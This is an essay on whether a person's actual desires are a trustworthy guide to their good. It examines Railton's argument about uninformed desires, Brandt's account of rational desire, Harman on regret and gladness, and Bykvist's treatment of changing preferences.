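# Whether Actual Desires Are a Trustworthy Guide to a Person's Good

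## Desire theories of well-being and the question they raise

Philosophers use "well-being", or "a person's good", to mean what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. A desire-satisfaction theory holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are satisfied. Its main rivals are hedonism, which holds that only the balance of pleasure over pain matters, and objective list theories, which hold that some things (knowledge and friendship are the usual examples) are good for people whether or not they want them.

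The idea is old, though for most of its history philosophers raised it to reject it. Heathwood (2016), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, finds it in Plato's *Gorgias*, where Callicles tells Socrates that a man who wants to truly live should let his desires grow and then satisfy them all. It took hold only in the twentieth century, especially among economists, who needed something they could measure. Choices, unlike pleasure, can be observed directly, and they seem to reveal preferences.

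An obvious difficulty for the theory is that people want things that are bad for them. In one of Heathwood's examples, someone badly wants a slice of cherry pie, unaware that they have recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. Whether a person's actual desires are a trustworthy guide to their good depends on what to make of cases like this one and on what "guide" means, since the word covers two quite different claims.

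### What the theory counts

A theory of well-being is concerned only with what makes a life good for the person living it. A life can be good in this sense and bad in nearly every other. Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, imagines a man who enslaves everyone on earth for the sake of his own welfare. His life is morally monstrous and a disaster for the world, but it may still go very well for him. Conversely, giving money to a development charity may be morally good, and good for the people it reaches, but Roger Crisp observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* that whether it is good for the giver remains an open question.

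Most desire theorists then count only intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake, and exclude instrumental desires, which are desires for something as a means. *The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood 2005) gives the example of someone who wants to turn on a CD player only because they want to hear the Pixies. Hearing the band benefits the listener, and turning on the player adds no further benefit. The restriction is mostly harmless, but it can exclude desires whose satisfaction seems to matter. A father who wants to see top grades on his son's report card seems better off when they arrive, even if he wanted them only for what they would lead to.

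The word "desire" is ambiguous. In a thin, behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, so someone who goes to a dull committee meeting out of duty wants to go. In a fuller sense, people want only what genuinely attracts them, so this person does not want to go. Heathwood, in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), argues that the fuller sense is the one that bears on well-being. If he is right, choices are less direct evidence of a person's good than economists have tended to assume, because they show only the thin kind of desire.

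With those restrictions in place the theory becomes a calculation. Heathwood's 2005 paper states the simplest version as three theses, and Lukas works with nearly the same ones. Every satisfaction of an intrinsic desire is good in itself for the person, and every frustration is bad in itself. The amount of good or bad equals the intensity of the desire. The value of a life, or of any stretch of it, is the sum of these amounts. In symbols, for a person with *n* intrinsic desires:

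W = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ

where *d* is the intensity of a desire and *s* is +1 if the desire is satisfied and −1 if it is frustrated.

Suppose Ana is deciding whether to take a job in another city, and has three intrinsic desires that the choice affects. Her score for a single month looks like this:

| Ana wants to | Intensity | If she stays | If she moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| do demanding work | 8 | −8 | +8 |
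| play in her quartet | 6 | +6 | −6 |
| live near her sister | 5 | +5 | −5 |
| **Total** | | **+3** | **−3** |

Ana is better off staying, even though her strongest single desire favours the move. She may also badly want a car, but only to get to rehearsals. On the theory, the car adds nothing to her well-being. Counting it as well would count the quartet twice, and would imply that the car benefits her even if the quartet has disbanded.

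The score for a longer period is the sum of the scores for the shorter periods within it. Twelve such months at home give Ana +36. If the quartet breaks up after six months and she still wants to play in it, each remaining month scores −6 + 5 − 8 = −9, and the year comes to 18 − 54 = −36. The result also depends on how strong her desires are, not just on how she ranks them. If her desire for demanding work had an intensity of 12 instead of 8, the order of her three desires would be the same, but staying would score −1 a month and moving +1. So anyone who uses the formula has to make the strong assumption that desires come in amounts that can be compared on one scale.

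In desire theories, a desire is satisfied when what the person wants is in fact the case. Lukas says explicitly that the person need not know about it or feel anything. Heathwood's 2005 version adds that the person must still want the thing when it comes, so someone who wants fame today but has lost interest when it comes tomorrow gains nothing from it.

The best-known objection to adding up satisfied desires comes from Derek Parfit. He imagines offering someone an injection of an addictive drug, after which they will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose and will always have one to hand. In Crisp's version, the drug gives no pleasure at all. If each morning's desire has an intensity of 9, the formula adds 9 to the addict's well-being every day for life, which implies that the first injection would benefit them greatly. Hardly anyone would accept it. Parfit's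 own remedy was a global theory, which counts only desires about one's life as a whole or some large part of it, and so ignores the daily craving. But some people have no desires of that kind, and it is hard to believe that nothing is good for them. The addict can know everything about the drug, so the problem of which desires to add up would remain even if everyone were well informed.

### Why hold a desire theory

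People differ greatly in what suits them, and the desire theory allows for this without special rules. It can imply that one person would do well in a monastery and another in a touring orchestra, because they want different things. It can also explain why certain goods look universal. Nearly everyone wants friends and wants to understand the world, so on this theory friendship and knowledge benefit nearly everyone. Heathwood (2016) suggests that if a rare person has no interest in either, it is at least as plausible that they gain nothing from them as that they benefit.

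The theory also avoids a problem for hedonism. Lukas borrows a case from Thomas Nagel in which a businessman greatly enjoys his life, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In reality, his wife and children hate him and his colleagues mock him behind his back. A hedonist has to call this an excellent life for him. A desire theorist can point out that he wanted love and respect, not the impression of them, and that he has neither.

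Desire theories also appeal to people who oppose paternalism, though this supports the theory less than it seems to. The economist John Harsanyi defended a principle of "preference autonomy", which holds that in deciding what is good or bad for an individual, the final criterion can only be that individual's own wants and preferences. If so, an official who overrides people for their own good has no separate standard to appeal to. But as Crisp points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no theory of well-being has direct moral implications. Someone can think that opera is good for everyone and still think that nobody may be forced to attend. Someone can also accept a desire theory and still allow paternalism. Suppose Ana, dazzled by the new job, is about to accept it, and a relative hides the offer letter. This raises her total from −3 to +3 a month, and the desire theory by itself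 gives no reason to object.

Most people drawn to desire theories are probably moved by a concern about alienation. It is hard to believe that something benefits a person who is completely indifferent to it and always will be. Peter Railton, whose 1986 paper is the source of much of the later debate, wrote that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must connect with what that person "would find in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if rational and aware. Wanting something is the plainest way of finding it attractive, so the principle ties a person's good to desire.

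The worry about alienation does not by itself establish a desire theory. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, separates two ideas that are both called subjectivism, the wider view that things are good for a person because of that person's favourable attitudes. The first is that a favourable attitude is necessary, so if Ronnie doesn't care about dancing, it is not part of his good. The second is that a favourable attitude is at least sometimes sufficient, so Ronnie can make something good for him by caring about it in the right way. The worry about alienation supports the first idea, but a desire theorist needs the second. Someone could respect the worry just as well by holding that knowledge is good for people only when they want it, and that counting blades of grass is good for nobody, however much they want to do it. The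 weight of the worry is also disputed. Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, argues that every theory of well-being has to allow some alienation from one's own good.

Railton's principle concerns what a person would find attractive "if he were rational and aware", and people are often neither. So the most persuasive reason for linking a person's good to desire leaves open whether the relevant desires are the ones the person has now.

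### Two meanings of "guide"

A thermometer reading is evidence of a room's temperature, which is independent of the reading. The reading is useful only to the extent that the thermometer is accurate, and a second thermometer can check it. In an election, however, the votes determine the result. A candidate who gets most of the valid votes wins because she got them, even if the voters were badly informed, and her winning is not a separate fact for which the votes are only evidence. A clerk may miscount the votes, but the winner still depends on the votes themselves.

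Calling desires a guide to a person's good can mean two things. The first is that wanting something makes it good for the person to get it, just as getting the most votes makes a candidate the winner. The second is that wanting something is reliable evidence that it is good for them, for reasons independent of the wanting. A hedonist can reject the first claim and still accept the second, because people often want what they will enjoy.

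On Heathwood's account, A. C. Pigou, writing in 1920, believed that welfare consists of states of consciousness and treated desires, measured by what people would pay, as indirect evidence of those states. Later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness and took preference satisfaction to be well-being itself, but the methods of economics changed little. Fumagalli (2025) defends a version of the later view in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* and draws the same distinction between preferences that constitute welfare and preferences that are evidence of it.

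Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that welfare cannot be preference satisfaction, because people's preferences are not always self-interested and because false beliefs lead people to prefer what is worse for them. They want economists to return to treating preferences as evidence of welfare. In their view, preferences reliably indicate what is good for people when those people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough for this purpose. That is a fair demand, especially given the second condition. People may not be good judges of options they have never tried or hold false beliefs about,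 and those are the cases that raise doubts about using preferences as a guide to welfare.

The two claims also need different kinds of support. Whether desires are good evidence of a person's good depends partly on how often people go wrong and about what, and testing this requires a standard of their good other than the desire being tested. Whether desiring things makes them good has to be argued from cases and what best explains them, since no survey could settle it. Crisp thinks the desire theorist has the explanation backwards, since people want to write a great novel because they think writing one is worthwhile, rather than thinking it worthwhile because it would satisfy a desire of theirs.

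Van Weelden's paper suggests part of an answer. When Ronnie wants to dance, he is thinking about dancing and not about his desire, but the desire can still explain, from the background, why dancing is good for him. (Lukas locates the good in the combination of wanting something and getting it, but the two views give the same totals of well-being.) Van Weelden's point answers the objection that people do not think about their own desires when they pursue things. It is a weaker reply to someone who is convinced that the novel would be worth writing whether or not they wanted to write it, and who may be right.

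The choice between the two meanings affects how a theorist can treat the craving for cherry pie. If desires are evidence of what is good for a person, the craving is misleading because the person lacked a crucial fact, and the theorist can disregard it without changing their theory of well-being. If desires make things good for a person, the theorist has to decide whether desires formed in ignorance of such facts count.

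Actualism is the version of the desire theory that counts a person's actual desires, including those based on ignorance or mistake. Its defenders, including Heathwood, hold that it can explain how it can be bad for a person to get what they want.

Idealised desires are what a person would want for themselves as they actually are, if they were choosing under improved conditions such as full information and sound reasoning. A theorist who thinks well-being depends on these desires can still consult a person's actual desires, but only as evidence of their idealised ones.

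## Railton's argument that uninformed desires do not recommend their objects

Railton (1986) gives an influential argument against counting desires formed in ignorance. It takes up three sentences of *Moral Realism*, a long paper that tries to show that there are moral facts and that people can investigate them in much the way they investigate other facts about the world. Before he turns to morality, Railton needs an account of what he calls non-moral goodness, which is what makes something desirable for a particular person, or good for them. He starts from desire and explains within a page why he goes further.

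### Desires compared with tastes

Railton calls a person's wants, conscious or unconscious, their "subjective interests", and he compares them to tastes. A person finds sugar sweet if they are constituted so that sugar, in ordinary circumstances, produces a certain sensation in them. Similarly, a person wants something if they are constituted so that it, in ordinary circumstances, excites a positive attitude or inclination in them. In each case, facts about the person, the object and the surroundings explain the response, and Railton calls these facts the reduction basis of the taste or desire.

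A reduction basis is objective. If Ana's constitution makes demanding work attractive to her, that is a fact about her, like her blood type, whether or not she has noticed it. Railton accepts that such facts are objective, but he does not identify a person's good with whatever their constitution makes them want, even though doing so could give value a scientific foundation. He objects that the desires these facts produce have "insufficient normative force to capture the idea of desirableness". The facts explain why a thing attracts someone without showing that it is worth having.

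Learning that sugar rots teeth doesn't make it taste less sweet, and nobody concludes that they were wrong about the taste. But learning more about something one wants can make one wish one had never pursued it. The qualification about ordinary circumstances doesn't remove this difference. It excludes the way sugar tastes to someone with a heavy cold, because most people don't have a cold most of the time, but it doesn't exclude wanting things in ignorance or in haste, which is very common. Railton says of his own desires that they "frequently reflect ignorance, confusion, or lack of consideration, as hindsight attests".

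### The argument in steps

The argument then takes a single sentence. Suppose Railton now wants something which, if he knew more about it, he would wish he had never sought. The fact that he wants it, he writes, "does not seem to recommend it to me as part of my good". Set out in full, the reasoning runs:

1. Whatever is part of a person's good recommends itself to that person.
2. Some of the things people want are things that, with better knowledge, they would wish they had never sought.
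3. Wanting such a thing does not recommend it to the person as part of their good, and in some of these cases nothing else recommends it either.
4. So wanting something is not enough to make it part of a person's good.

Railton states premise 2 and the first half of premise 3, and leaves the rest to the reader. The second half of premise 3 is necessary because something a person wants in ignorance may have other merits. A man who unknowingly takes a job under a bullying manager may wish he had never applied, but the work may be absorbing. The argument needs a case with no such merits. Suppose Clara longs to become a fellow of a learned society, unaware that it now sells fellowships to anyone who sends a cheque. If she knew, she would wish she had never applied, and nothing recommends the fellowship apart from her wanting it.

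Railton argues against the claim that wanting a thing makes it good for a person to get it. He denies that a desire counts towards a person's good however little the person knows, as a vote counts in an election however little the voter knows. He doesn't claim to have proved this, only that an uninformed desire does not "seem" to recommend its object. Premise 3 is a judgement he expects readers to share, and whether they should depends on what "recommend" means.

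### What "recommend" demands

Premise 3 would be false if a thing only had to attract a person to recommend itself to them, since Railton takes wanting something to be the same as being attracted to it.

A thing might instead recommend itself by giving the person a reason to act. This reading also causes trouble, because Railton says earlier in the paper that it would be hard to understand someone who sincerely claimed to have an end but denied that it gave them "even prima facie grounds for action". So on his view, Clara's desire gives her some reason to fill in the form. But a reason to pursue an end is different from a reason to think that the end is good for you. Someone bent on revenge has a reason to look up an old enemy's address, but that is no evidence that revenge would be good for them.

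Railton gives a better clue a few pages later, where he imagines a person who wants something but wonders whether it is really part of their good. He thinks this doubt typically arises when people feel that they know too little about the thing, themselves or the world, but it can also arise when they suspect that they are not thinking well, perhaps because a few striking features of the thing have captivated them. If Clara begins to have such doubts, reminding her that she wants the fellowship won't help, because she already wanted it when the doubts began. It would help to learn that she would still want herself to want it if she were fully informed and rational. Railton says that this news would presumably weaken the doubt and that the opposite news would strengthen it. On this reading, a thing recommends itself to someone when some consideration in its favor bears on their own doubt about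 whether it is good for them, and the mere fact that they want it does not.

People can know what they want and still doubt whether it is good for them, which counts in favour of Railton's argument. If wanting a thing were enough to make it good for someone, a person who knew what they wanted could hardly have this doubt. It would be like finding sugar sweet and then wondering whether one finds it sweet. Railton (1989), in *Naturalism and prescriptivity*, observes that people ordinarily treat beliefs about someone's good as true or false, and use them in explanations. They say, for instance, that a man swings less wildly between enthusiasm and disappointment now that experience has given him a clearer idea of what is good for him.

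The doubt could also be about Clara's overall good. She might be sure that the fellowship would be good for her in one respect and still wonder whether it would be good for her overall, once she had paid the fee and faced her colleagues. Heathwood relies on a similar distinction when he argues that satisfying an ill-informed desire is bad only in its effects. Railton, too, separates "a good" for someone from "the good" for them on balance. His phrase "part of my good" suggests that he means the former, but most real doubts about what one wants fit the latter at least as well, so they support premise 3 less than they first appear to.

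Even after learning that she would want the fellowship with full information, Clara could ask whether *that* makes it good for her. If the possibility of doubt were enough to disqualify a desire, it would disqualify informed desires too. Railton avoids this result by claiming only that news about one's informed desires would presumably shift the doubt. He concedes that neither reason nor logic may require the shift, which might be "merely psychological", but he accepts this because he thinks a naturalistic theory of value should start from such psychological facts. As a result, he could not point to any error made by someone who learned of their ignorance and didn't care.

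### The requirement that a person's good can attract them

Premise 1 is close to the principle that a person's good must be able to attract them if they are rational and aware. This principle about alienation draws many people to desire theories. Railton stated it in *Facts and values* (2003, first published in 1986). He calls an account of a person's good "intolerably alienated" if it allows that their good could leave them cold even when they are rational and aware.

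This is a necessary but not sufficient condition for something to be part of a person's good. It rules out anything that would not appeal to a person even if they were thinking clearly and knew the facts, so it is consistent with the argument about uninformed desires. The words "if he were rational and aware" also mean that a thing may be good for a person who feels nothing for it now.

Philosophers disagree about how much attraction the principle requires. In *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, Fanciullo describes Ann, who finds her job tedious and meaningless, whose family manipulates her and whose religion shames her. It would be absurd to insist that these things are intrinsically good for her. Philosophers have usually explained this by saying that a thing is good for someone only if they take a valuing attitude towards it, a formulation Fanciullo takes from Dale Dorsey. Fanciullo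 thinks this requirement is too strong. Infants, cats and dogs don't seem capable of valuing anything, yet an infant's happiness is surely good for the infant. And a person who spent a lifetime enjoying food, dancing and books without ever valuing the enjoyment would still have a better life than someone who spent it staring at a wall. Fanciullo's own proposal requires only some positive feeling in connection with the thing, even if the feeling isn't directed at the thing itself.

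The point about infants also counts against premise 1 if a thing recommends itself only by bearing on a person's doubts, because infants have no doubts about their good. For them, the premise can mean only that their good is able to attract them. This does not defeat the argument, which targets the general claim that wanting is enough. That claim is false if it fails for even one adult who is able to ask Clara's question. In the stronger sense, though, premise 1 does not hold for every creature that can fare well or badly.

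### What does not follow

The argument does not show that desires are usually poor evidence of a person's good. Railton needs only one case like Clara's, however many other desires are well judged. He does say that his own desires "frequently" reflect these faults, but he offers only hindsight in support, and the argument does not depend on how often they do. Later in the paper he describes people's actual wants as better or worse approximations of what is best for them, which allows that most of those wants may be quite good approximations.

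The argument also doesn't establish that a desire recommends its object whenever it is informed. Railton goes on to define a person's good by what a fully informed version of that person would want them to seek, but this further proposal needs its own defence. He admits that it may have unattractive results, since cruel or philistine things might be good for people with unusual natures. He would rather call such things morally bad or aesthetically worthless than claim that they could never be good for anyone, which he regards as wishful thinking.

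If Railton's argument works, it shows that wanting something is not sufficient to make it good for a person. The argument leaves open whether wanting is necessary, though on Railton's own account something can be in a person's interest even if they feel no desire for it.

### Ignorance, confusion and lack of consideration

Premise 2 depends on the faults that Railton attributes to his desires. He names three without defining them, but they are easy enough to tell apart.

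Ignorance is the lack of a relevant fact, as when someone wants to rent a flat without knowing that the bar downstairs plays music until three in the morning.

Confusion is a muddle in what a person believes or infers. A roulette player who has watched red come up six times in a row wants to put his savings on black because he thinks black is due. He may have seen every spin and know exactly how the wheel works, but he has drawn the wrong conclusion from what he knows.

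Lack of consideration is a failure to bring to mind something one already knows. For example, a woman happily accepts an invitation to spend two weeks on a friend's yacht. She knows she has been sick on every ferry she has taken, but she was picturing the sunshine and didn't think of it.

Each fault is corrected differently. The tenant only needs to be told about the bar. The roulette player needs to reason better, and another fact about roulette may only reinforce his theory. The sailor only needs to recall vividly what ferries are like. So when Railton writes of what he would wish if he had "better knowledge" of a thing, the phrase must cover sound reasoning and vivid recollection as well as extra facts, or his argument would apply to only one of his three faults. This broad reading fits his description of the fully informed self, which has faultless instrumental reasoning and vivid knowledge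 along with complete information.

### Whether intrinsic desires can be mistaken

A desire theorist may find these examples irrelevant because they involve instrumental desires, which desire theories already ignore. The tenant wants the flat as a place to sleep, and the gambler wants to bet on black to win. If only instrumental desires could rest on ignorance or confusion, Railton's argument would not count against the simplest desire theory.

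In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt gave the fullest argument that intrinsic desires can also be mistaken, and Railton acknowledges a debt to his work. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt calls a desire intrinsic if the person would still have it after setting aside all thought of its object's probable consequences. He tests the desire by what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly calls relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. The procedure excludes anything else that might change the desire, such as rewards, value-laden language or the prestige of the person giving advice. Brandt counts a desire as irrational if it would not survive this procedure, and as rational otherwise.

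Brandt expected information to have this power because he thought people acquire desires largely by association. Someone has a pleasant experience around a thing they are indifferent to, and comes to like it. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper describes three ways this process can be undone on Brandt's theory. People can come to associate the thing with something unpleasant. The pleasant experience can stop accompanying the thing, until the liking fades. Or people can remind themselves how the thing differs from others that resemble it, which Piper considers the most important of the three for Brandt's argument.

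Brandt lists four ways in which people come to have mistaken desires. Piper illustrates each of them:

| How the desire arises | Example |
|---|---|
| From a false belief | Someone wants to be a stockbroker to satisfy his parents' wish that he be financially secure, when they care more about his happiness |
| From advertising or culture, without experience of the thing | Someone dislikes a low-prestige occupation that might be quite satisfying in practice |
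| From an untypical example | Someone whom a dog once bit assumes that all dogs are apt to bite |
| From severe deprivation early in life | Someone who was poor as a child is driven to accumulate wealth |

The list supports Railton less than one might hope. The would-be stockbroker wants the job as a means, so his case is no better than the tenant's. The person who was bitten may come to dislike dogs in themselves, long after they stop thinking about bites, and that would be an intrinsic aversion that arose from a bad inference. Wealth is the clearest example of something people can want for its own sake, but the desire to accumulate it is also the one in which a mistake is hardest to find. A woman who grew up poor may have this desire while knowing everything there is to know about money and her childhood. Piper doubts that thinking about her early poverty would weaken the desire, and suggests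 that it might strengthen it by giving her grounds to congratulate herself on how far she has come. In the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper concludes that Brandt has found a way to separate psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational desires from irrational ones.

A bad origin also doesn't show that the thing desired is worthless. Heathwood gives the example of a man who watches late-night infomercials until he wants nothing more than a vacuum device for cutting hair. If the device arrives and he remains glad to have it, then in Heathwood's view he is better off, however manipulative the advertising was. That seems right, but it is no objection to Railton, who asks what the person would wish if they knew more, not where the desire came from. A contented owner might not regret the purchase even if he understood how the advertisers had influenced him.

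Railton offers some evidence that deeper desires respond to belief. He says that people who differ markedly in their desires about careers or ways of life tend to differ markedly in their beliefs, and that as their beliefs become more similar, their desires do too. He cites no data for this, and the pattern could have other causes. People may adopt beliefs that suit what they already want, or a shared upbringing could give them similar beliefs and desires.

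Intrinsic desires can also be mistaken in a simpler way, which doesn't depend on any theory of how people learn to want things. People can want something for its own sake and be wrong about what it is. Brandt's definition allows for this because it excludes thoughts about a thing's consequences but keeps whatever belongs to the person's concept of it, which may be badly out of date. Clara is in this position. She may not want the fellowship for money, invitations or anything else it would lead to, but she is mistaken about the fellowship itself.

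A defender of actual desires could reply that Clara really wants the esteem of scholars, which she never gets, so the theory already counts her desire as frustrated. For many people in her position, that is probably right. But people often come to want a thing for itself after they have stopped thinking about what first made it attractive. Suppose Clara has wanted those letters after her name since she was a student and no longer thinks much about what they stand for. She gets them, never learns what the society has become, and goes on wanting them for the rest of her life. The simplest desire theory implies that the letters benefit her in proportion to how badly she wants them. Railton's premise 3 is most plausible here, because her desire is the only reason to think the letters are good for her, and that desire depends on her ignorance about the society.

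Railton's test also differs from Brandt's in how it treats desires that no amount of information can change. Sennett objects that an alcoholic may have lost his family, job and friends, know precisely why, and still want to drink as much as ever. His desire survives every relevant fact, so it is rational by Brandt's definition. Brandt accepted this consequence for desires that people have learned so early and so firmly that nothing will extinguish them. Railton asks whether a person with better knowledge would wish never to have sought the thing, and someone can wish that while still wanting it badly. If Sennett's alcoholic wishes he had never started drinking, his craving does nothing to recommend the next drink as part of his good.

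## When later regret shows that a desire was mistaken

Railton's only evidence that his desires often go wrong is what he thinks of them afterwards. Most people can remember something they wanted badly and now wish they had left alone. Such regret doesn't always show that the desire was a mistake, because regret has many causes, and some have nothing to do with what the person knew.

### Informed regret and felt regret

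Railton's argument depends on informed regret, which is the wish a person would have, if they were better informed, that they had never sought something. Felt regret is a wish the person actually has, and either kind of regret can occur without the other.

Railton describes a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which people often can't detect in themselves, and milk would make it worse. Suppose he drinks the milk, feels worse and blames homesickness. He never regrets the milk, though he would if he knew what it had done to him. People can also regret a choice that was good for them. A man who wanted to stay in his old job turns down an offer from a start-up, then reads that its staff have all become rich, and wishes he had gone. The story is false and the start-up is about to close. If he knew this, he would be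 glad he stayed.

People also use "regret" for something weaker than either of these. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, distinguishes an all-things-considered wish not to have done something from the mere recognition that there was something bad about doing it, or something good about the alternative. If Ana stays with her quartet and her sister, she may say for years that she regrets turning down the job, and still be sure that she would turn it down again. Only the all-things-considered wish matters to Railton's argument, because it concerns things he would wish he had never sought.

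### Where felt regret comes from

Marek has wanted for years to live in a particular cottage by a river, for its own sake. He buys it, and a few years later he deeply regrets buying it. Whether his regret counts against his original desire depends on what happened in between.

Marek may have learned that the cottage floods most winters. The surveyor had noted this in a report that Marek didn't finish reading. His desire for the cottage depended on the false belief that it stayed dry, so his regret is evidence that the desire was mistaken.

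Suppose instead that under the kitchen there is an old mine shaft that no map shows and no surveyor could have found. Marek isn't to blame for not knowing about it, but it counts against his desire as much as the flooding does, because Railton asks what a person would wish if they knew more, including things they could not have found out.

Regret over bad luck is different. Marek may have known that the river floods about once in two hundred years, accepted the risk, and been flooded in the second winter. He wouldn't have bought the cottage if he had foreseen the flood. Railton gives the fully informed self complete information about the person's circumstances and the laws of nature, but doesn't say whether this includes future events. If it does, every unlucky choice reveals a mistaken desire, which is hard to accept. Buying the cottage turned out badly for Marek, but he was right that the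 chance of a flood was small, and the flood doesn't show that anything else he believed about the cottage was false.

Tastes also change. Marek may have loved the quiet at forty-five and want cafés and company at fifty. If he has learned nothing new about the cottage and now wants other things, his regret is no evidence that he was wrong at forty-five. But he can find it hard to tell whether his tastes have really changed, because a man who discovers he never liked solitude as much as he imagined is also likely to say his tastes have changed.

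A depressed person may regret nearly everything. If Marek's regret begins after a bereavement and lifts when his mood does, and he has learned nothing new about the cottage, then grief explains the regret. Low mood can draw attention to a real fault that a happier person would ignore, so it is worth waiting to see whether the regret remains once he feels better.

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to overestimate how predictable it was. After the freak flood, Marek may "remember" that he always had doubts about the river. If he found an old letter in which he had weighed the risk sensibly, he should stop feeling foolish, though he might still wish he lived elsewhere. The bias mostly distorts how much people blame themselves. It also weakens Railton's remark that hindsight shows how often his desires reflect ignorance or confusion, because people looking back on a bad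 result tend to exaggerate how confused they were. This doesn't defeat his argument, which needs only one clear case.

### Being glad of a choice that was a mistake

A choice that changes a person's tastes raises a further problem. Harman discusses the reverse of regret, being glad of what one did. She means preferring what happened to the alternative, whether or not one feels happy about it.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realises that if she works, she will be glad of it the next day, and concludes that she should work. That seems sensible, but a fourteen-year-old thinking of having a baby can reason the same way. She can expect that if she conceives now, she will love the child and will not wish she had waited. She may well be right about this, but it is still a bad reason to conceive at fourteen.

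The reasoning appears to rest on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. It says that a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will reasonably prefer it in the future, and that she will then be in no worse a position to know the facts or to judge what is valuable. A similar principle about beliefs is plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and a later self who knows at least as much can serve as an expert. Harman argues that preferences are different because they can reasonably depend on whom a person loves, which changes. The mother reasonably prefers the life with her child in it, even if she can see that things would have gone better had she waited. The girl does not yet love this child, so she has no such basis for preferring to conceive.

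Harman's more controversial case is about parents whose deaf baby could have a cochlear implant. If they decide against it, they will come to love the deaf adult their child becomes, and will reasonably not wish he were different. Harman thinks they should choose the implant anyway, because she thinks deafness limits a person's life in ways that deaf culture does not outweigh. Some deaf people reject that premise, but her argument against the principle doesn't depend on it. The argument requires only that the parents don't have to prefer a deaf child now just because they will prefer one later.

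One objection is that love has warped the mother's judgement, so that her later preference is unreasonable. Harman replies that the mother need not be wrong about anything, because she may grant that waiting would have been better overall and still not want to exchange her child for the better outcome.

Another objection is that the girl will be glad whatever she does. If she waits, she will have a different child in her twenties and be glad of that one, so the two predictions cancel out. Harman agrees that this shows something has gone wrong, but she thinks it doesn't explain what. When people expect to be glad either way, they usually infer that both options are reasonable, and conceiving at fourteen is not. Choosing the option one would be *more* glad of doesn't help either. Harman imagines a mother of four who is only just coping. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably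 worse off, yet she would be more glad to have had the child than to have been prudent, because love stirs stronger feelings than prudence does.

Philip Pettit raised the worry that this shows only that the principle fails where love is involved. Harman answers that once the general principle has failed, there is no reason to believe a narrower version of it. Her answer seems too hasty, because if a person has learned more and her attachments have stayed the same, the comparison with an expert is as good as before. Harman herself accepts that later gladness is usually evidence for a choice, unless something defeats it, such as misleading information, attachment to a particular person, or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

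It is less clear that regret can mislead in the same way. Someone would need what Harman calls a reasonable aversion, which would make it reasonable to wish a choice undone even though it was best in every way the person should care about. She considers torture as a possible example, but a woman who had to undergo torture to save her child's life could not, it seems, reasonably regret it. Harman leaves the question open. Regret may therefore still be a fairly good sign that something was wrong with a desire, even though a lack of regret is a poor sign that the desire was sound.

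Her cases also show that a test of informed regret must specify whose point of view counts, and at what time. If properly informed, the fourteen-year-old may wish that she had never wanted a baby so soon, but the mother she becomes will never wish this. Railton's definition supports using the girl's point of view. In a footnote, he says that what is good for a person at a given time depends on facts that hold at that time, and sets aside the question of how interests change.

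### People who will regret whatever they do

Some choices lead to regret either way. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers someone who is thinking of getting married. If they marry, they will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that their own falls short, and prefer to be single. If they stay single, they will keep their more modest standards and prefer to be married. Bykvist represents such cases with a grid of numbers, where a positive number stands for liking a life as a whole and a negative number for disliking it:

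| | Attitude to the married life | Attitude to the single life |
|---|---|---|
| If they marry | −2 | 0 |
| If they stay single | +8 | +6 |

In each row, the life the person is not living has the higher number. Bykvist's solution counts only each possible self's rating of the life it leads. The married self gives marriage −2 and the single self gives single life +6, so staying single is better for this person, even though they will go on wishing they had married. The +8 does not count because it is the single self's rating of marriage.

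Bykvist shows that the simplest way of deducting for regret can rank a life that leaves a person cold above one they like. This method takes how much the person likes their life and subtracts how much more they would like the best alternative. If someone likes their life at +20 but can picture a blissful one that they would like at +100, their life scores 20 − 80 = −60. A duller life that they felt nothing for, and in which they envied only the +20 life, would score 0 − 20 = −20 and so rank higher. Bykvist adds that a separate deduction is unnecessary, since the misery of regret already affects how much people like their lives as a whole.

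A defender of idealised desires may say that the two selves would agree if both were fully informed. Bykvist thinks this is true of people who want to be married only as long as they go on wanting it. Once they learn that marriage will disappoint them, they lose interest. But someone who regards marriage as sacred wants to be married whether or not they will enjoy it. Learning that they will be disappointed needn't change that, so two fully informed selves with different ideals can still disagree.

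The approach requires comparing the strength of attitudes between different possible selves, which sceptics may doubt anyone can do. Bykvist points out that people make similar comparisons all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He also doesn't need to measure precisely how strong the attitudes are when a person would like one life and dislike the other, as in the marriage case.

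In *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time* (2022), Bykvist extends the idea, which he calls diagonalism, to different periods of one life. In his example, a young man likes his adventurous life at +4 and the quiet old age he expects at +1. When he is old, he likes his quiet life at +2 and his youth at +1. According to diagonalism, his youth was the better period because he liked it more while living it than he likes old age now. His later preference for a quiet life doesn't reduce what his youth was worth to him. In *Diachronic or Counterfactual?* (2025), Moreno uses Bykvist's grid of scores to argue against diagonalism and explain away its appeal.

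Bykvist assumes that the attitudes he compares are equally informed and rational. His answer therefore applies to Marek's new taste for cafés, but not to the case of the unread page in the surveyor's report. It also implies that life is going well for people who like it only because they have got used to deprivation, unless the way they adapted disqualifies their attitudes.

### Choices that nobody can make with full information

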